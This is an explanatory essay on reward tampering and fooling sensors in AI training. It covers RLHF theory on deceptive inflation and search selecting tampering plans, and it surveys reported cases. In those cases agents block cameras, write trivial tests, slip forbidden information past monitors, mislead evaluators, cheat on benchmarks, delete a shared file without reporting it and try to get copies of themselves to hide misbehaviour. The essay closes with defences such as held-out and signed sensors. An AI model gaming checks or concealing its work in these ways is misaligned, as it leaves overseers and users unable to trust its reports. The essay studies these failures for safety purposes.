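An agent that already had a causal goal would have no use for a delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goal over its model of the world, so that a false picture does not count as success. The agent then needs an accurate model, because acting on a wrong one can do harm. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may come to harm while trying to dry their hair.

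### A path to reward that bypasses the state

Everitt and colleagues represent the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. This is the part of their diagram that matters here:

```
              ┌──→  S₂  ──┐
action A₁  ───┤           ├──→  O₂  ──→  reward R₂
              └──→  Θ₂  ──┘
```

A₁ is the agent's action, S₂ the state that follows, O₂ the observation and R₂ the reward. Θ₂ is how the observation depends on the state, and taping a picture over the camera lens changes it. On the upper path, the agent brings a diamond and the camera shows it. On the lower path, A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂, the agent alters the camera and the reward rises without any change to the diamond. Both paths pass through O₂, so they give the same reward if they produce the same observation.

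They illustrate this with a simulated grid that contains a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can push the real diamond there, or it can visit a special square that adds a fake diamond to its view. The fake diamond stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture stuck to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

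An agent has no incentive to tamper if the diagram has no path from its actions to its reward through Θ₂. A path shows only that there may be an incentive, because the agent must also be able to tamper, and tampering must increase its reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues to get reward.

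If the agent sees through the same camera that determines its reward, tampering with the camera also deprives the agent of information, which may reduce its later rewards. Giving the agent a separate camera removes this disadvantage and strengthens the incentive to tamper.

Some designs remove one reason to tamper. If an agent evaluates plans with its current reward program, instead of trying to maximise whatever number the program will produce later, it gains nothing by rewriting that program. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, describes this as a solution to the easy part of the problem. The hard part is that an AI uncertain about people's values may have a reason to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

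The SmartVault already uses something like the recommended design, since a fixed model of the owner's ratings evaluates each predicted video before the AI acts. Rewriting that model would not raise a plan's score, but tampering with the camera still could, because it changes the video that the model evaluates.

### What people's comparisons teach

Lang and colleagues prove a more exact result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers widely use to train chatbots. In a simple form of RLHF, people compare two examples of the system's behaviour at a time, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a policy, or rule for choosing actions, to maximise the predicted reward.

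As before, G(s) is the true value of a sequence of states s, and V(o) is the value people expect after observing o, given their belief B(s | o). That belief need not be rational or accurate. The proof also uses the observation kernel P(o | s), the probability that people observe o when s occurs. The kernel is deterministic if each s always produces the same o, although many state sequences may produce that same o.

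A policy π then has two values:

J(π) = the average of G(s) over the state sequences that π produces

J_obs(π) = the average of V(o) over the observations that those state sequences produce

J measures how well things go, and J_obs measures how good they look. Proposition 4.1 shows that if observations are deterministic and people make unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises J_obs.

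This follows from the formula for people's choices. They prefer observations o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), so the log-odds are β(V(o) − V(o′)). Dividing by β gives the difference in value between the two. Enough comparisons therefore determine V up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Standard RLHF assumes that people see the whole state, so it treats V as the value of what happened. If people did see everything, the same calculation would recover G, and training would favour the truly best policy.

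Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which appearance and reality can come apart. For each state sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy. Compared with some reference policy,

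- a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a larger overestimation error and a higher J_obs;
- a policy shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller underestimation error and a lower J.

A policy that shows deceptive inflation looks better partly because people overrate it more. A policy that shows overjustification gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues' example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

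Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to RLHF. Suppose observations are deterministic. Let T be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs, and L a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then, relative to T, L must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy, overestimates raise its apparent value above its true value and underestimates lower it, so

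E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

L looks better than T but is really worse, so the right-hand side is larger for L. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

[E⁺(L) − E⁺(T)] + [E⁻(T) − E⁻(L)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, L shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification.

The theorem does not imply that RLHF always goes wrong, because the policy that looks best may also be the best. It also does not cover the SmartVault example, where all three plans look equally good, so the honest one also maximises J_obs.

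Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values as the model assumes, but they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also describe an unrealistic case in which nothing goes wrong. If people know exactly what policy the AI follows and reason perfectly about its effects, J_obs equals J, because they know how often a good-looking result is fake and their estimates are right on average.

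Better judgement does not always help when people can't see the difference between two outcomes. In another of their examples, an AI can choose a, b or c. Option c is best, but its result usually looks the same to people as b's, and is occasionally the same as a's. If people's choices favour the result that looks like b's, RLHF selects b, because b produces it every time. If their choices favour a's result, RLHF selects a. No pattern of preferences would lead RLHF to select c over both a and b.

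### An assistant that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues give numbers for their example of a software assistant that can hide error messages. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, and may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general computing. People see only a log.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another point, because people would rather know about it. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, people think the AI is equally likely to have stopped after installing them or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

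A hidden failure also produces this log, but its actual value is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. People who see the log value it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, whereas a failure recorded in the log is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore makes the failure look 2 points better, although it is actually 1 point worse.

| Policy | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and record any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
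| Try to install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation because people overestimate that policy by 1.5 points on average but don't overestimate the honest one.

People would have to be very suspicious to prevent this. If they thought there was an 80% chance that a silent log concealed a failure, they would value it at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8, which is still better than −4. The policy stops gaining from hiding errors only when people put that chance above 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations with an artificial rater, the trained policy switched exactly where Lang and colleagues' formula predicted.

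Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, and people are 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But stopping produces a silent log, which people value at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA has a real and apparent value of −2.5 on average, while a hidden attempt has an apparent value of about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, although it will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the AI gives up 3.5 points of real value to avoid producing a silent log that people would distrust.

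Lang and colleagues also test a version of RLHF that accounts for what people can't see, but it doesn't stop the AI from hiding errors in the first of these two cases.

### Searching for the best-looking plan

A system that searches through many plans can also end up tampering, even if very few of the plans involve it. Suppose the vault's AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 10 tamper with the camera and score 0.97. The scores of the other 9,990 follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, but tampering would plausibly score well because a fake video can show whatever the plan requires, while an honest attempt to stop a thief can visibly fail.

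A score of 0.97 is 3.7 standard deviations above the honest mean. Only about one honest plan in 9,300 does that well, so

expected honest plans at 0.97 or above ≈ 9,990 / 9,300 ≈ 1.1

share of plans at that level that tamper ≈ 10 / (10 + 1.1) ≈ 90%.

Only one plan in a thousand tampers, but among the plans that look this good, nine in ten do.

The danger increases with the number of plans the AI searches. Suppose each plan has a one in a thousand chance of tampering and the highest possible score is 0.97. The AI carries out the plan with the best score, breaking ties at random. An honest plan is worth its score, and a tampering plan is worth nothing.

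| Plans searched | Chance that the chosen plan tampers | Its average score | Its average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.97 | 0.09 |

A short search probably won't find a tampering plan, so searching a little further mostly finds better honest ones. In a long search, the score keeps rising while the true worth falls sharply. An owner who saw only the scores would think the longer search had worked better. The chance of tampering levels off at 90% because a very long search also finds honest plans with the top score.

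The result depends heavily on how hard the task is. If the honest plans had a mean score of 0.70, about 35 of the 9,990 would reach 0.97, and only 22% of the plans at that level would involve tampering. With a mean of 0.50, almost no honest plan would reach 0.97, and more than 99% of the plans at that level would involve tampering. A high score is therefore most likely to come from tampering when the task is hard to do and easy to fake.

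The follow-up to Wentworth's essay describes a similar danger, the problem of "siren worlds". People can't inspect the whole universe, so a search for the future that looks best to them may find one that is good only in the parts they inspect.

### When the argument fails

These arguments apply only if the system is able to tamper. A program that can only choose chess moves can't alter the result the referee records. As systems become more capable, they may find ways to tamper that their designers overlooked, and people are likely to give them more tools and access. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and experiments have since tested this on newer models. Isolation may still protect against even a very capable system, because greater skill doesn't help if there is no way to tamper.

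Tampering may also take more effort than doing the task. If both earn the same reward, an agent that takes effort into account will choose whichever requires less. Suppose protecting the diamond takes 0.2 units of effort and faking it convincingly takes 0.5. The agent will protect the diamond. If better thieves raise the effort of protection to 0.8, it will fake the diamond instead. Additional checks can make faking harder, because the fake has to pass all of them.

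Greater capability can make honest work easier as well as tampering, so it doesn't always make tampering more attractive. If both take half the effort they originally did, protecting the diamond is still the better choice. The advantage of honest work shrinks if faking gets easier faster than honest work does, or if people give better systems harder tasks.

Another possibility is that the system never tries tampering in training, in which case reinforcement learning by trial and error can't reward it. If each attempt at a task has a one in a million chance of including successful tampering, there is about a 10% chance that it will happen at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it is almost certain to happen in 10 million. Once it has happened and earned a high reward, training makes it more likely to happen again, even if the system doesn't understand what it did.

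This protection probably weakens as systems become more capable. A system with a good world model can predict that a plan will fool the camera without having tried it. The SmartVault's search needs only a predictor that correctly forecasts what the camera will show, not previous examples of tampering.

Finally, the trained system may not pursue its reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward by definition, but training only strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. A system that earned reward by protecting diamonds might come to care about diamonds and refuse a delusion box, much as many people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Everitt and colleagues leave aside what goals a trained system ends up with, so their analysis doesn't show how likely this is.

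It is unclear whether this protection weakens as systems become more capable. A more capable system may better understand how people calculate its reward without wanting that reward. A system with some other goal could still learn to tamper if it happened to tamper during training and received a high reward. If a separate search chooses plans by their scores, as in the SmartVault, it can choose a tampering plan even though nothing in the system wants reward.

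## What trained AI systems have done

Theory can show that a reward favours tampering, but it can't show whether a trained system will find a way to tamper or whether people will notice. The evidence on both questions ranges from a simulated robot in 2017 to commercial AI systems in late 2026.

### A hand in front of an object

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used RLHF to train simulated robots and video-game players without giving them a score. People compared pairs of short video clips, which covered less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 70 hours of experience and about 900 comparisons, which took a person under an hour.

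OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera was working properly, but a flat picture doesn't show depth, and moving a hand in front of an object is presumably easier than grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge distance.

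### A blocked camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world in which an agent can interfere with a camera. The world is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

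The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30, the honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the other earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so in their own scoring, which the agent never saw, the second box cancelled the point for the first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original team's released results for a neural network. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%.

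Farquhar and colleagues then changed how the agent learned. Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so the action at time t is worth

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where T is the last step. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns nothing at the time, but training credits the push with the extra point that comes later. The changed method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits the action only with

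r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help. The extra point no longer counts in favour of the push, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it. With this training, the agent blocked the camera in 0.0% of cases and did the task properly in 99.9%. Even an agent that began by blocking the camera every time learned to stop.

The overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated its approval from the ideal behaviour. Heath replaced it with models that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were short, so the agent may not have learned enough.

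### Language models that undermined their own checks

Farquhar and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model of the kind used in chatbots. In one task it had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that would pass them. A second model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Every test was correct and the program passed them all, but it couldn't sort. Tests the researchers had held back exposed the failure. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

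The other task concerned loans. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

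0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities this way also made the model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that they depended on nationality.

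An accident in the experiment suggests that the model was not learning to evade a monitor, although it appeared to be. In one run the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

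### Evaluators who judged worse after training

The checks that failed in these two tasks were automatic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models on human approval would lead them to mislead people. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers with no time limit had determined the right answers to the questions, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

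The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a general reward model based on people's ratings of chatbots and once with a reward model made for this task.

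| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

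The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their mistakes were not due to less effort.

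A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much this reveals about normal training. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passages, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. In a rerun of the original setup, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

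When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared. It also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened passages, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation, although that model learned little. They reran only the setting with the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design.

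The critique does not change the fact that the human evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but it does suggest that the reward encouraged bluffing to an unusual degree. A reward model that is not given the passage is in much the same position as the vault's owner, who can see the video but not the pedestal. The experiment therefore fits Lang and colleagues' result about training on partial observations, but it is weak evidence of how often developers create such conditions by accident.

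### Agents that take shortcuts

By 2026, language models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors. People often judge this work with automatic tests, and an agent that can use a computer may be able to get to the tests, the answers or the scoring program.

*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents cheat when researchers have planted an opportunity to do so. It covers ten categories, including mathematics, office work and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists cheating rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

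Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, told IT Brew that his team first noticed the problem while testing agents on freelance jobs. For instance, an agent might use an image generator to fake a convincing rendering of a 3D model it had never built, then give the picture to the client.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a separate comparison that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The test had 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

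According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases, compared with 11% on CheatBench. The two tests differ in how they tempt a model to cheat and in what counts as cheating, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

### Three ways to score the same cheating

Cheating can also distort measurements of an AI system's abilities. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June before its release. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

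METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it found hidden code containing details of the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
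|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rule for counting cheating matters a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 3/7 or about 43% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts these tasks within the model's 50% horizon. Discarding attempts left METR with no results for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

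None of the three numbers is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

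In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Hidden mistakes and invented data

Concealing misbehaviour is different from cheating on a test, and METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did both. OpenAI had also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

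In September 2026 OpenAI published more cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that models hid mistakes and made up data, and that OpenAI set out how it would disclose such incidents in future. In *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, Moon (2026) quotes the company as doubting that the industry had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

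A model that invents data gives a false report without altering any instrument. A person who relies on that report has the same problem as readers of Rossel's account of Theresienstadt. Companies that use agents to save labour are especially at risk, because the report may be the only part of the work that anyone reads.

### Error, habit and concealment

A false result can be an honest error, where the system tries to do the task and gets it wrong. It can be a habit that training strengthened because it earned reward, whether or not the system represents anyone as being misled. Or it can be deliberate concealment, where the system has information people would want and acts to keep it from them.

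| Case | What went wrong | Did people miss it at first? | What revealed it | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Evaluators formed a false belief from an accurate picture | Yes, the evaluators did | OpenAI does not say | Habit |
| Gridworld | The agent blocked the sensor | Nobody was watching; the camera missed it | Researchers could see the whole grid | Habit |
| Trivial tests | The model weakened the check | The automatic grader missed it | Tests kept back by the researchers | Habit |
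| Loan summaries | The report carried forbidden information | The automatic monitor missed it | Changing only the nationality | Habit |
| Wen's question-answering model | False arguments misled evaluators | Often | Answers from readers without a time limit | Habit, mixed with guessing |
| Wen's programs | Wrong programs passed evaluators' tests | Often | A fuller set of tests | Habit, mixed with error |
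| Deleted file | The agent damaged the state and did not report it | Unknown | Gray Swan's scenario | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Scores did not reflect honest work | Not in the cases METR counted | METR's checks for cheating | Rule-breaking, with some concealment |
| OpenAI's incidents | Reports hid mistakes or contained invented data | Unknown | Testing at OpenAI | Some concealment |

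Wen's question-answering model shows why these categories are hard to separate. Its confident arguments for wrong answers look like deception. But if the shortened passage did not contain the answer, the model was hiding only its lack of an answer, because it had learned that confident arguments are rated highly.

The gridworld agent's blocking of the camera is an unusual kind of habit, because exact planning produced it in one version of the experiment. The researchers computed the best action for every possible arrangement of the boxes. But the resulting plan represents the camera as an obstacle that ends the episode, and it doesn't represent a person who might be fooled.

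The best evidence of deliberate concealment is GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to get another copy of itself to hide something. An honest error would not explain such an instruction, which is also more specific than a general habit of writing reassuring reports. But the attempt doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of deceiving people. The model may have learned during training that visible misbehaviour reduces reward, and applied that lesson in a new situation. Mazeika told IT Brew that models may inadvertently learn to hide their misbehaviour in this way, a possibility he described as mainly theoretical until recently.

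### How common this is in ordinary use

Researchers arranged most of these cases. Farquhar and colleagues designed their tasks so that hacking would be rewarded, and told the programming model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training. CheatBench deliberately includes opportunities to cheat, while many office tasks have no answer key to steal. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, and Mazeika says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

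The rate can be much lower where researchers have audited runs without planting anything. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles. Of 464 successful runs, 16 (3.4%) succeeded by finding published solutions or overwriting tests. This figure leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed, and it comes from a benchmark, not from paying customers' work.

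The sceptic can add that people caught all these cases, often by ordinary methods such as running more tests or reading what the agent had done. METR finds this partly reassuring. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring catches fairly open cheating, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

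As with the human frauds, however, a list of exposed cases can't reveal how many remain hidden. The rate of misbehaviour that people observe is

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection.

When the observed rate of misbehavior falls from one model to the next, the rate alone can't show whether the new model misbehaves less or hides it better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12.5% of its tasks and monitors catch 80% of those cases, so the observed rate is 10%. If the next model's observed rate is 2%, it may be misbehaving in only 2.5% of tasks, with monitors still catching 80% of cases. Or it may be misbehaving as often as before, with monitors catching only 16%.

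A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. METR raises this worry about future models, and it saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being tested. Planting opportunities to cheat makes cheating easier to detect, because researchers know where to look, but an agent that declines those opportunities may still take others, so CheatBench warns that a low score is not evidence that an agent doesn't cheat. METR thinks outsiders who test a model only before release can't establish whether it has become more honest or just better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

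## Adding checks and changing what is rewarded

Developers who can't see inside an AI system can still make tampering harder or less rewarding. They can add checks that a fake would have to pass, or change how they collect and interpret the feedback that trains the system.

### Held-out sensors

Suppose the vault's owner hides a scale under the pedestal and never uses it in training. The AI learns to predict only what the camera shows, and its plans are scored only on that footage. If the camera shows a diamond while the scale reads zero, the owner knows something is wrong.

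A hidden sensor is more useful if it measures something the known sensors don't, such as weight or sound. A plan that fools the known cameras may also fool a hidden camera by accident. A screen in front of a whole row of cameras fools the hidden ones along with the known ones, and with many known cameras, the easiest fake may be a counterfeit stone that looks right from every angle. But a search that scores plans by the cameras does not favor fakes that also weigh the right amount.

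The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how held-out sensors can fail when the owner also trains the AI to answer questions. The owner might check the held-out sensors before grading the AI's answers, hoping to reward honest reporting. But a human simulator could predict the readings from all the sensors, including the held-out ones, and answer as a person who had seen them would. This takes little extra computation if the AI can notice the held-out sensors or work out where people probably put them.

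Hidden sensors also become less informative if developers keep redesigning the system until the alarm stops. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the developers' approach is sound, and 80% of their designs are honest, 15% fool only the camera and 5% fool both sensors, or it is unsound, and the figures are 5%, 75% and 20%. If the first design passes the hidden check, the chance that it is honest is

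(0.80 + 0.05) / (0.85 + 0.25) ≈ 77%.

If three designs fail and the fourth passes, the chance falls to about 22%, because three failures suggest that the approach is unsound. This calculation assumes that the developers learn nothing about the hidden sensor from the failures. If they do learn something, they may steer later designs towards fakes that pass it, which would lower the chance further.

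### Hypothetical sensors

The owner could install sensors at random places and angles, instead of hiding a few, and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The owner could then use the model to predict what a thousand other sensors would show without building them. This might expose a fake that looks right only from certain directions.

This approach may fail because every sensor in the training data really existed. When the owner describes one that doesn't exist, a model with a good understanding of the world may detect that the description is false. It might then treat the description as a false entry that somebody typed into the data, and predict whatever usually follows such entries. To give the intended answer, it would have to make predictions about a hypothetical world with an extra sensor, which it never had to do in training.

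Even a correct prediction of what the extra sensor would have shown may not help. If the vault's AI would have found that sensor and tampered with it, the correct prediction is the tampered reading.

Some fakes would also go undetected by any number of untampered sensors. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. This fake would pass nearly any investigation.

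### Experiments after the event

The owner could also wait until the vault's AI has acted, then ask another AI to design an experiment. The second AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. Because the machine would not exist until then, the vault's AI could not disable it in advance, as it could a permanent sensor.

But people still have to carry out the experiment and read the result. The vault's AI may have incapacitated them, or it may control whatever records the result. One defence is to run experiments through the same cameras and motors that the AI uses, so that it can't disable them without limiting what it can see and do. But the AI might build other tools for its own use, or it could make the camera show an innocent video and hide the information it needs in details too fine for people to notice.

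An AI rewarded for exposing tampering could always propose an "experiment" that rigs the sensors to produce alarming results. It could do this even if no one had tampered with the vault beforehand, so the results would not show whether anyone had. The owner could allow only experiments simple enough to understand, but these might not uncover a clever fake.

Another idea is to count steps. If undoing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch, the owner can distrust any state in which a short series of actions produces alarming results. The Alignment Research Center answers with an example in which tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N steps. A simple attempt takes 200 steps, and undoing it takes 10. If the AI takes 1,100 steps to tamper, undoing it takes 100.

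| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it | Compared with 200 steps to tamper from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Much shorter |
| 1,100 | 100 | Half as long |
| 2,100 | 200 | The same |
| 3,100 | 300 | Longer |

The post claims that undoing the 1,100 steps takes longer than tampering from scratch, but its own numbers don't support this. The formula includes a fixed 100 steps in every attempt, so undoing the work takes as long as the shortest possible attempt and half as long as the simple one. The argument does work with a larger N. If an AI uses 3,100 steps, exposing the tampering takes 300, so the most heavily tampered vault can look the safest.

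This also requires the old tampering to block new tampering. If the experimenter could still rig the sensors in 200 steps, the heavily tampered vault would look just as suspicious as an honest one.

The owner might instead check whether small changes to a plan turn it into obvious tampering. An AI that puts a false picture on a screen has to specify the picture somewhere, so a slightly different plan might make the screen show something impossible. That would expose the method even if nobody understood it. But some plans may stop working if they are changed at all. In an extreme example, the AI first installs a device that will cut its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Any change to the plan then shuts the AI down, so none of the similar plans tampers visibly.

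### Signed sensors and surprise inspections

A camera can sign each frame with a secret key, attaching a code that nobody could produce without the key. If the code also depends on a fresh random number from the owner, an old recording will fail the check. Codes like these could have exposed the looped readings at Natanz if operators had checked them on equipment the malware did not control. They would not have helped with the pressure sensors whose calibration the attackers may have changed, because those sensors would have signed their own wrong readings.

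A signature shows only which device took the picture, so a tamperer can still put a fake in front of the lens. To counter this, the owner could attach a tag with its own secret to the diamond. A laser would send the tag a new challenge in every frame, and the camera would record the tag's reply. At a thousand frames a second, a thief would have a millisecond to extract the secret or redirect the signals without missing a reply.

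The weak point is the connection between the tag and the stone. The replies show only that the tag is working, so a thief who takes the diamond and leaves the tag behind defeats the system without breaking any cryptography. The tag could destroy its secret when someone tries to detach it from the stone, but it would need its own sensors to detect the attempt.

Surprise inspections work against fakes that exist only part of the time, like Volkswagen's clean exhaust. If the diamond is missing for a fraction f of the time and the owner makes k visits at random moments, the chance of finding it missing at least once is

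1 − (1 − f)^k.

When f is one half, five visits give a 97% chance of catching the theft, but only if the thief doesn't know when the owner is coming. At Theresienstadt, the SS had months to prepare for the Red Cross visit and chose the route. Surprise visits also don't help if a convincing copy stays on the pedestal day and night.

### How much the worst case matters

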